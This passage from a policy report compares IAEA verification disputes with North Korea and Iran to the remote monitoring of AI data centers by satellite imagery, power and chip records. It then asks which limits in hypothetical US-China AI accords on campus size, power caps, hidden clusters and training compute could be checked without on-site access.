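The United States, meanwhile, gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures that were missing from North Korea's declaration. Both resembled nuclear waste storage facilities, and the North Koreans had camouflaged them with planted trees and other means. One was the military building from the September visit. The other stood across the road from a waste store that inspectors had already seen.

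### The special inspection

The IAEA first asked for another informal visit, which its officials thought North Korea would accept more easily than a special inspection. The agency said in a statement on the dispute that it had never made a special inspection at an undeclared site.

North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. The agency answered that it had no interest in non-nuclear military work, but that a military label could not exempt a site from inspection. It added that its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites. The samples made this a strong answer, because without them the demand would have relied on pictures from a government that North Korea considered an enemy.

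On February 9, 1993, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, formally requested access to both sites. The Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the agency, declared on February 25 that access was "essential and urgent." The United Nations later recorded that North Korea was willing to keep discussing the inconsistencies but would not open the sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on March 12. On April 1 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

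The samples had shown that North Korea's declaration was unreliable, but they came only from material the country had chosen to present, so they could not show where any other plutonium was. In January 1993 the agency could say only that there might be more of it, "grams or kilograms." Kilograms could have been a large part of the plutonium needed for a bomb.

The satellite images showed inspectors where to look, but not whether the structures contained waste or what was in it. To estimate how much plutonium North Korea had separated, inspectors needed samples from those sites, but North Korea refused to let them take any.

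A refusal does not prove guilt, since a site may hold real military secrets. But the agency offered to discuss ways to protect such secrets while still taking samples, and North Korea did not accept, which makes an innocent explanation less likely.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal on June 11, a day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE International, an antinuclear group. It was still refusing to open the two sites in January 1994, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard (1994)). That spring it removed the fuel rods from its reactor. NK News' *May 30, JUCHE 82 (1994)* reports that the way it removed them ruined the tests that could have revealed how much plutonium it had already produced. Those tests were the agency's other way of finding this out, besides inspecting the two sites.

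### How Iran's undeclared sites became known

In 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that they had found another inside a mountain at Fordow, which Iran had reported to the IAEA only days earlier. Satellites could photograph both construction sites, but analysts cannot tell from a large excavation alone that it will hold centrifuges.

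The IAEA investigated Iran's covert nuclear work from 2002 to 2015. The agency paused while the 2015 nuclear deal was in effect and opened another major investigation in 2019, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. The 2019 investigation concerned four locations and drew on documents that Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse in 2018.

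In August 2020 Iran agreed to let inspectors visit two of the locations. The International Crisis Group reported that they entered the first under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was applying provisionally, and took environmental samples. Samples from three of the four locations eventually turned out to contain particles of processed uranium. The agency had suspected these places because of documents and images, and the particles confirmed that nuclear material had been there.

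The agency completed its assessment on May 31, 2025. It found clear evidence that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations at the four locations but no evidence of a current illicit program, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. The second finding was less conclusive because Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, so for four years inspectors had been unable to visit suspicious places outside the declared plants.

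They knew the declared plants well. Before June 2025 they inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, and they measured the uranium itself. The agency estimated that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this. Weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, but the agency counts the uranium-235 in the material. By that measure Iran had

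440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has likewise warned that the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs (the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026)).

### The loss of access

On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance over the undeclared locations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, its fourth. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the attack on June 22, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors. As the strikes began, Iran had told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and would explain them later (Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA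 Safeguards in Iran?*).

Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the end of August. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities, but Iran canceled the agreement in November. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every declared facility that had not been bombed, except an unfinished power station with no nuclear material. They had not entered any of the bombed facilities. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. In the following months the agency could inspect only Bushehr.

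The agency has lost what it calls "continuity of knowledge," the unbroken record of measurements, seals and visits that allows inspectors to trust earlier measurements. If inspectors returned now, they would have to measure the uranium again, and if some were missing, they might not be able to tell when it had left. The agency's guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month, but by mid-November 2026 it had not checked Iran's for 17 months.

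Some of the loss predates the war. Since February 2021 inspectors have had no access to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuges, so the agency does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. With a reliable count, it could have estimated the maximum size of any secret enrichment plant. In the same month Iran stopped following a rule that requires it to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. The older rule requires a report only 180 days before nuclear material arrives at the facility.

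### What satellites could show in 2026

Without access, the IAEA relied heavily on commercial satellite images. The table summarizes its findings from February and June 2026, published in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) and *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

| | What the agency saw in the images | What it could not establish |
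|---|---|---|
| Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its 20 and 60 percent enriched uranium | Regular vehicle traffic near the entrance | Whether the uranium was still there |
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Activity at both, and later damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz | The nature and purpose of the activity |
| Heavy water plant at Khondab | Severe damage | Whether Iran had stopped all its work on heavy water |
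| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Nothing it could identify as the plant | Its exact location, its condition, and whether it contained uranium |
| Enriched uranium | Nothing | The amount, composition and location |

The images were most useful for assessing damage. Iran reported an attack on the Khondab plant on March 27, and two days later the agency saw from images that the damage was severe. On October 27 Grossi told the Security Council that remote monitoring had found no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities. He added that "nothing replaces access," according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites but 440 kg of uranium*. His statement is good evidence that Iran had not begun large-scale reconstruction above ground, but much weaker evidence about work in tunnels or at a plant whose location the agency does not know.

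The uranium is far harder to monitor than the buildings. The stock enriched to 60 percent is uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature. It would weigh about 650 kilograms and take up about 130 liters, less than a bathtub holds. Iran would have to divide it among many containers for safety, but trucks could still carry it. A satellite might photograph the trucks without showing what was inside.

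The agency's position was unchanged in its next report to member states, sent on November 13. Its inspectors could not locate the 440.9 kilograms or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about the new plant at Isfahan (Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). It could not rule out diversion, but it did not conclude that Iran had diverted anything.

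Others have been more willing to guess. Grossi said in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the uranium had not moved since the 2025 strikes (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places the new enrichment plant inside the Isfahan tunnels. It also names another tunnel complex, Pickaxe Mountain, as a possible site for rebuilding the centrifuge program. These judgments would help inspectors decide where to go first, but inspectors would still need to visit the sites to check them.

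### Why Iran keeps inspectors out

Iran told the agency in February that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while the threat of attack continued. In the autumn, Iran said talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while the American president was openly threatening its nuclear facilities. It has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. When the United States offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the money might tempt inspectors to spy. The agency replies that Iran cannot suspend its legal obligations, and Grossi has proposed a gradual return to inspections.

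Iran has some reason to fear inspections, because inspectors who found its enriched uranium would also identify a target. Attacks on Iran have twice followed IAEA findings since mid-2025. This is an extreme form of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. But fear of bombing cannot fully explain Iran's limits on inspections, because Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol more than four years before the first strikes. A government that had moved its uranium to a secret plant would also cite the risk of attack, and satellite images cannot show which explanation is true.

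The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The Council is divided, and at one meeting that year China and Russia voted against even adopting the agenda (United Nations' *Non-proliferation*). As in North Korea, the agency could establish that Iran was denying access but could not force it to open its sites.

### The five questions

Safeguards under the NPT are meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons. Satellites can photograph many of the buildings where states process this material, but the images often do not show what the buildings are for, and satellites cannot measure the material inside.

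North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors is an established violation. The samples also showed that its declaration was inconsistent, but nobody outside the country could determine how much plutonium it had hidden. Inspectors in Iran established through access and sampling that the government had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. No one has established that Iran has diverted uranium since June 2025.

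In North Korea, inspectors noticed the first inconsistencies about two months after the declaration, and the agency detailed its concerns to a North Korean minister less than five months later. Much of the work at Iran's four locations dates from the early 2000s, so the agency took roughly 15 years to detect it. The North Koreans had given inspectors the evidence that contradicted their declaration, while the Iranian locations were outside the plants that inspectors routinely visited.

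Neither dispute has ended in a return to compliance. North Korea never opened the two waste sites for the inspection Blix had requested. In mid-November 2026, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of every declared facility except Bushehr.

The NPT remains in force. North Korea announced its final withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Iran is still a party, and its safeguards agreement is still legally binding.

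## What satellites can show about AI data centers

The largest AI data centers draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city, so they are much easier to monitor from outside than Iran's missing uranium is.

No treaty limits AI data centers, so they have no compliance record. But private researchers already track them with commercial satellite images, permits and company statements. Much of this work comes from Epoch AI, a research organization with a public database of the largest known sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) examines in detail what images can show at two sites. Its author also helped annotate images for Epoch's database, so the two sources are not independent.

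### Why the sites stand out

A data center is a building full of computers stacked in racks. An ordinary rack uses about 10 kilowatts, but a rack of 72 recent Nvidia processors uses more than 100, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Almost all of this power turns into heat. Air conditioning cannot remove it fast enough, so a liquid carries it from the chips to outdoor equipment that releases it into the air. Satellites can usually photograph this equipment.

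The Federation's study focuses on hyperscale data centers, which have a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Their main features are recognizable in images with 50-centimeter resolution, and commercial satellites now produce sharper images than that.

| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, roads and new buildings | Changes between images taken weeks or months apart | About 10 meters, available free | Early construction looks much the same for any large building |
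| Main halls | The largest buildings on the site, often with flat, pale roofs | 50 centimeters | Warehouses look similar, but have trucks and loading bays around the edges |
| Substations | Gray lots with transformers and thin steel frames | 50 centimeters | They may serve a neighboring site. In China and hot countries they are often indoors |
| Gas turbines | Large units in neat rows, with round exhaust stacks | 50 centimeters | Many sites have none, because their power comes from elsewhere |
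| Backup generators | Rows of narrow, pale boxes without fans | 50 centimeters | They resemble shipping containers |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with large round fans on top | 50 centimeters | Some other large buildings have them too |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with a grid of small fans | 30 centimeters or finer, to count the fans | Other cooling equipment can look similar |

A single feature is weak evidence of a data center, so Epoch looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. Images taken during construction can reveal more than later ones because, before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

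High-resolution images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer, which limits how often private researchers can check a site. A government with its own satellites would not face this limit.

### From cooling units to megawatts

The amount of cooling equipment indicates how much power a data center can use. Epoch identifies the type of equipment, counts the units, and estimates how much heat each can remove from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. It derived this relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Epoch AI's *Methodology* then gives two formulas:

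IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the facility's total power capacity to its IT power. Epoch normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

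At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 megawatts under standard conversions. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power would be between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

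Few estimates are likely to be that close. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be twice or half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch has found smaller errors in practice. Its estimates almost exactly matched the two cooling capacities it could confirm, and in other comparisons they were 77 to 118 percent of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. Epoch calculates that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

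These error figures may be somewhat too low, because Epoch adjusted the model using the same reference data. A model's estimate can also be badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. When Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much.

Other evidence can catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources on power capacity, which gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147. The permits and company statements let analysts check an indirect estimate against a better figure. American seismologists lacked a similar check for Soviet tests because they did not have known explosion yields. Analysts would lose part of this check if a foreign government published no permits.

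### From megawatts to chips

Estimating the number of chips requires another step. For chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch uses

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 accounts for the power used by other equipment in and around the servers. A building with 180 megawatts of IT power would hold about 103,000 chips if each chip drew 1,000 watts.

Satellite images don't show which chips a data center contains. Epoch usually infers the type from what the owner was buying shortly before the building opened. It then expresses the site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would have the same peak performance.

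Computing capacity per megawatt depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI credits Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,180 per megawatt. Its entry *Huawei Horinger* lists 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt, for a Chinese site that uses Huawei's Ascend chips. An analyst who knew only the Chinese site's power and assumed the Colossus 2 ratio would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5, a larger error than Epoch expects in most of its power estimates.

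Even a correct chip count shows only a site's capacity. Epoch AI says average power use is typically 60 to 80 percent of the maximum. The same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions with an existing one, and a count of cooling fans does not show which they are doing.

### How much Epoch has found

In November 2026 Epoch's database covered 99 data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch estimated that these data centers held about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total exactly.

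*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that an early version of the database, launched in November 2025, covered about 15 percent. The share then tripled in about a year but has since almost stopped rising. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44 percent with 86 sites in September 2026, so 13 more sites added only about one percentage point. New sites elsewhere may have kept pace with those Epoch added, or the added sites may have been small.

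The missing half is not necessarily secret, since Epoch concentrates on large, recent sites and on the United States, where local governments often publish permits. Records are sparser elsewhere. Richardson, Yi and colleagues compiled public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026). They could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects, and they note that some countries deliberately underreport their computing projects. Epoch may not know which company is renting the chips even at a site it has studied closely.

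### Checking a company's claims at Ajman

The Federation's first case is a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna Data Centers, planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. On October 15, 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground. A free satellite image from the previous day supports this. Although its resolution is only ten meters, it shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter.

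On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and bare ground in the eastern part of the site. The Federation concludes that Khazna could not have completed the steel by April 21. What looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but if it meant the term in its ordinary sense, the announcement was about four months early.

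Khazna had first promised to open in the third quarter of 2025, but in April it said it would finish the initial phase in December 2026. The Federation found the later date more realistic, since a data center usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation.

A company that wants to impress investors may exaggerate its progress, while a state hiding a treaty violation would be more likely to understate it. Satellite images taken at intervals could expose either falsehood if analysts know where to look and the difference between claimed and actual progress is visible from outside.

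### Counting turbines at Colossus

The second case is Colossus, the older of two data centers that xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, Tennessee. The site has three substations. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 megawatts for one of them, and the Federation assumed that another of about the same size would supply as much. The utility's later statements broadly confirmed the estimate, though the first substation turned out to supply 142 megawatts. But the estimate depended on a figure that the utility had chosen to publish.

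The cooling equipment gave a much less precise estimate. The study reports that Epoch's method put total power between about 200 and 500 megawatts, a range that includes the published expected capacity of 300. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* advertises estimates "within surprisingly narrow margins," but a monitor could not have used this one to tell whether the site was below a limit of 250 megawatts or far above it.

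Counting the gas turbines worked better. According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but a specially commissioned flight photographed 35 in the spring of 2025. After members of the public complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October 19 shows 12.

The Federation of American Scientists calls the 35 turbines a clear breach of the permit and points out that a satellite could also have counted them. The case resembles the SALT I disputes that ended well, in that the limit applied to objects in the open, everyone knew the permitted number, and the owner changed its behavior after a complaint. But Memphis residents could complain to authorities with power over xAI, while governments that accuse one another usually have no such authority to turn to.

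### Telling whether a site is running

The Federation concludes that optical images are good for tracking a data center's construction but poor for monitoring it once it is finished. Construction changes a large area over many months. After the center opens, an analyst may see little more than parked cars, which show that people are at work but not what the computers are doing.

Epoch's work on Huawei's Horinger site, in Inner Mongolia, suggests this conclusion is slightly too pessimistic. Between June 2025 and August 2026 Epoch judged that three buildings there had begun operating. Part of the evidence was colored smears over some cooling fans. A satellite can record different colors a moment apart, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each. In March 2026 Epoch also saw condensed water vapor over one building's cooling towers. Another building had towers but no vapor, and a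 crane still stood over it, so Epoch concluded it was not yet running at full capacity.

Such clues can show that a building is in use, but not how much computing is done there. The images are also infrequent. Epoch had seven high-resolution images of the site by late August, so the computers could have been idle or busy for weeks between two images.

Thermal images measure heat directly and can be taken at night. The British company SatVu sells them at a resolution of 3.5 meters. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the images show which chillers and substations are active and can reveal the start of operations days or weeks before a public announcement. SatVu has said that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK.

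These are a vendor's claims, and the Federation lists thermal imaging as a subject for further research. The idea is physically sound, since a busy data center has to get rid of more heat than an idle one. But clouds block thermal infrared as they do visible light. A data center that gives off plenty of heat also may not be training AI models. The one in SatVu's own picture is a bitcoin mine in Texas.

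### Electricity and chip records

Electricity records can provide a continuous measure of activity, which satellite pictures do not. Most commercial buildings use much more power during the day than at night, while a data center's use is high and nearly constant. The electric company would certainly notice a data center that drew 10 megawatts or more.

It is harder to tell whether the customer runs AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, point out that smelters, paper mills and chip factories also use power around the clock. Cryptocurrency mines are large power users too, and American officials have identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. The records also belong to utilities, so a foreign government would normally need the host country's cooperation to see them. In arms control terms, sharing them would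 be a cooperative measure.

Researchers can also use chip records to trace where the world's supply has gone. Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

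The upper limit is too high to be reassuring. Epoch puts Stargate Abilene, one of the largest sites in the world, at about a million H100-equivalents. Tracing a chip to its owner also does not show which building it is in. The IAEA had a similar difficulty in North Korea, where samples suggested undeclared plutonium but did not show where it was.

Chip tracking could work better for new chips than for old ones. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from a small number of factories to their destinations. If they did so reliably, monitors would only have to search for chips that had left the factories before tracking began.

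Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend concentrating on chips rather than relying on finding secret data centers. They add that companies may learn to train one model across many smaller sites, which would make the size of any single building a poor guide to the scale of training. Under their approach, a monitor would not have to find each data center without help, but the approach relies on inspections or on security devices in the chips, so it is not remote monitoring.

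### The skeptics and the reply

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, researchers on AI computing, argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation, their main objection was that analysts cannot easily tell how many chips a building holds, what type they are or how much power they use.

The Federation accepts that optical images do not show chips, but says they can still verify construction and visible equipment and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch adds that a data center's cooling equipment is hard to miss. Thousands of workers may also help build a single site, so Epoch thinks a secret effort like the Manhattan Project would be much harder for AI than it was for the atomic bomb.

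Heim and Pilz are still right that satellite images don't show how many chips a data center has or what type they are. Epoch can estimate both at many sites, but it relies on sales data, company statements and assumptions about what an owner would install. Heim and Pilz's objection about power is weaker now, because Epoch's estimates of power capacity have usually been fairly close where it could check them, though actual consumption remains uncertain.

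Whether satellite estimates are accurate enough depends on the size of the discrepancy a monitor has to detect. If a state declared a 100-megawatt data center and images showed enough cooling for 300 megawatts, ordinary error probably would not explain the difference. If the images suggested 130 megawatts, the difference would be within Epoch's usual error, and accusing the state of a violation could repeat the mistake the United States made with Soviet nuclear tests.

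### Searching for undeclared sites

All of these methods work best when analysts already know where a site is. Epoch usually starts with a lead, such as a news report, a permit or a company announcement. The New York Times alerted it to new Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Once Epoch knew that some were in Madison County, it searched images of the area, found freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park, Epoch also happened to find others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

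The Federation doubts that finding a data center without any lead is feasible, even for hyperscale sites, because their buildings may be too ordinary to recognize. Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about facilities above 10 megawatts, which could run roughly 10,000 H100 processors. Cooling towers usually make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt AI facility could fit into about 2,000 square meters, and large cooling towers would look odd beside such a small building. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

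Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to recognize data centers in images. The program identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. They acknowledge that one test does not establish how small a site analysts could find. At around 1 megawatt, a data center's cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 0.1 megawatt the building has nothing distinctive on the outside.

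The number of sites to check also grows quickly as the minimum size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese facilities. The same work puts the number above 0.1 megawatt at 10,000 to 30,000. Other buildings that look or operate like data centers would make the list longer.

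A search of so many sites produces false leads even if the method is very accurate. The following figures are assumptions, chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose that there are 20,000 candidate sites and that 2 of them are covert AI data centers. The search correctly flags 90 percent of covert sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones. On average it would produce

true leads = 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

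false leads = 19,998 × 0.01 ≈ 200

The analysts would have about 200 false leads and at most 2 true ones. Fewer than one lead in 100 would point to a real violation, even though the method wrongly flags only 1 percent of innocent sites.

With 1,325 candidates instead of 20,000, the same method would produce only about 13 false leads, a manageable number. This is the main reason large undeclared sites would be easier to find than small ones.

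Analysts could also check the flagged sites by a second method. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would reduce the 200 false leads to about 2, but it would also lower the chance of catching both covert sites from 81 to 66 percent. The two methods would probably make related mistakes, however. A cryptocurrency mine may have outdoor cooling equipment, a warm roof and constant electricity use, so analysts could mistake it for an AI data center whether they used optical images, thermal images or power records.

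Koopmanschap and Barten add that a state could conceal a facility, and that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

A remote search therefore produces a list of suspicious sites. The host country could shorten the list by declaring its data centers and sharing its electricity records, but the monitor would have to trust those records or check them. Inspectors would have to go inside the remaining sites to clear them. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and at that rate, visiting every site in the first example would take about 11 years. Without a right of access, the monitor would have to keep suspecting about 200 innocent sites or ignore a list that probably included a real violation.

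## Proposed AI agreements: which limits could be checked without access

The United States and China have begun to discuss the risks of AI, but neither has accepted a limit that satellites or inspectors could check. Researchers have drafted several agreements with such limits. Some limits cover buildings, which a monitor can see, and others what the computers inside are doing.

### Where the American-Chinese talks stand

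At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence." The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

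The channel is meant to keep an incident or misunderstanding from growing into a security crisis. Days before the two leaders met again in November, VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operating and that most communication still went through senior officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

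The November meeting took place in Shenzhen on the 19th. The next day Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account was more general, quoting Xi as calling for closer communication to ensure that AI always stays under human control (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026)).

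TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments also still have to decide which operations count as major. Even with a clear definition, monitoring would be very difficult, because a satellite can photograph a missile launch but cannot show whether an officer or a computer program ordered it.

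A limit on the computing power used for AI does not seem close. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

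Six American companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and in December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The accord is domestic, so it gives China no way to check what the companies do.

### A hypothetical accord

Suppose that two governments nevertheless agreed to four rules:

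1. Neither builds a new data center campus with a capacity above 500 megawatts.
2. Each declares its existing campuses and keeps every one within its declared power capacity.
3. Neither has an undeclared cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.
4. Neither trains an AI model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that a computer performs.

The 500 megawatts in the first rule is invented for illustration. The 10,000 H100-equivalents is Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of the smallest facility that satellites can reliably recognize. The training limit comes from real proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten found four from 2025 that would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues) sets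 it at 10²⁵. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues), is a complete draft treaty that bans training above 10²⁴.

### New campuses and power caps

The limit on new campuses would be the easiest to check from outside. A 500-megawatt campus takes many months to build and needs extensive outdoor cooling equipment, so satellites would probably reveal it well before it opened. Applying the rule to every large data center would restrict ordinary cloud computing along with AI, but the monitor would not have to work out what the computers were for.

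The estimates would still be too rough to apply the limit strictly. Given Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a campus estimated at 550 megawatts might be legal, while one estimated at 1,000 almost certainly would not be. The governments could allow for this by agreeing in advance how large a discrepancy would justify a complaint.

The agreements would also have to define a campus. Otherwise a company could build two 400-megawatt sites across a road from each other, connect them with cables and claim to have complied. The visits to Russian biological sites ran into a similar problem when Russia defined a site by its legal boundary.

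Checking the power cap on declared campuses depends on the same kind of evidence. An owner who wanted another 200 megawatts would normally have to add cooling units, transformers or gas turbines, and satellites can photograph all of these. But outdoor equipment indicates only how much power a site could use. If the accord capped actual consumption, the monitor would need the utility's records or a meter at the site.

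A power cap also leaves the owner free to install better chips. If the owner of a site like Huawei's in Horinger could buy chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the site's computing capacity would rise about two and a half times without any change in its power supply or cooling. The Soviet Union did something similar under SALT I when it put larger missiles into silos that the agreement allowed. The governments could close this gap by exchanging data on the chips at each campus, but someone would have to go inside to check the data.

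### Hidden clusters

Satellites would be less reliable for finding undeclared clusters, especially if a government tried to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a cluster ten times the accord's limit would be hard to hide, though they cannot rule out that one could be hidden.

Other remote methods need more cooperation from the host country. Aircraft can photograph a building from the side and show details a few centimeters across, but the host can deny them its airspace, just as it can withhold electricity records. Neither aircraft nor satellites could identify a small cluster hidden in a shipping container, and a 12-meter container can hold a hundred H100-equivalents and their cooling equipment.

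The accord would therefore need challenge inspections to resolve suspicions raised by satellite images. These visits could be fairly brief, because an inspector would only have to determine whether a suspicious warehouse held racks of AI chips, bitcoin miners or frozen food, which doesn't require seeing any software. Such a visit would expose less than an inspection to find out what a data center had been training.

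### From megawatts to a training run

The limit on training is different because it concerns the use of the chips over time. The total amount of computing in a run is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run actually achieves. Take a campus at the accord's limit of 500 megawatts and assume a peak PUE of 1.2, as Epoch AI does for companies such as Google:

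IT power = 500 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 417 megawatts

If the campus has as many H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power as Colossus 2, about 1,180, it holds

417 × 1,180 ≈ 490,000 H100-equivalents

Nvidia rates the H100 at just under 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. Assume a utilization of 40 percent. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so a run on the entire campus would use

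490,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

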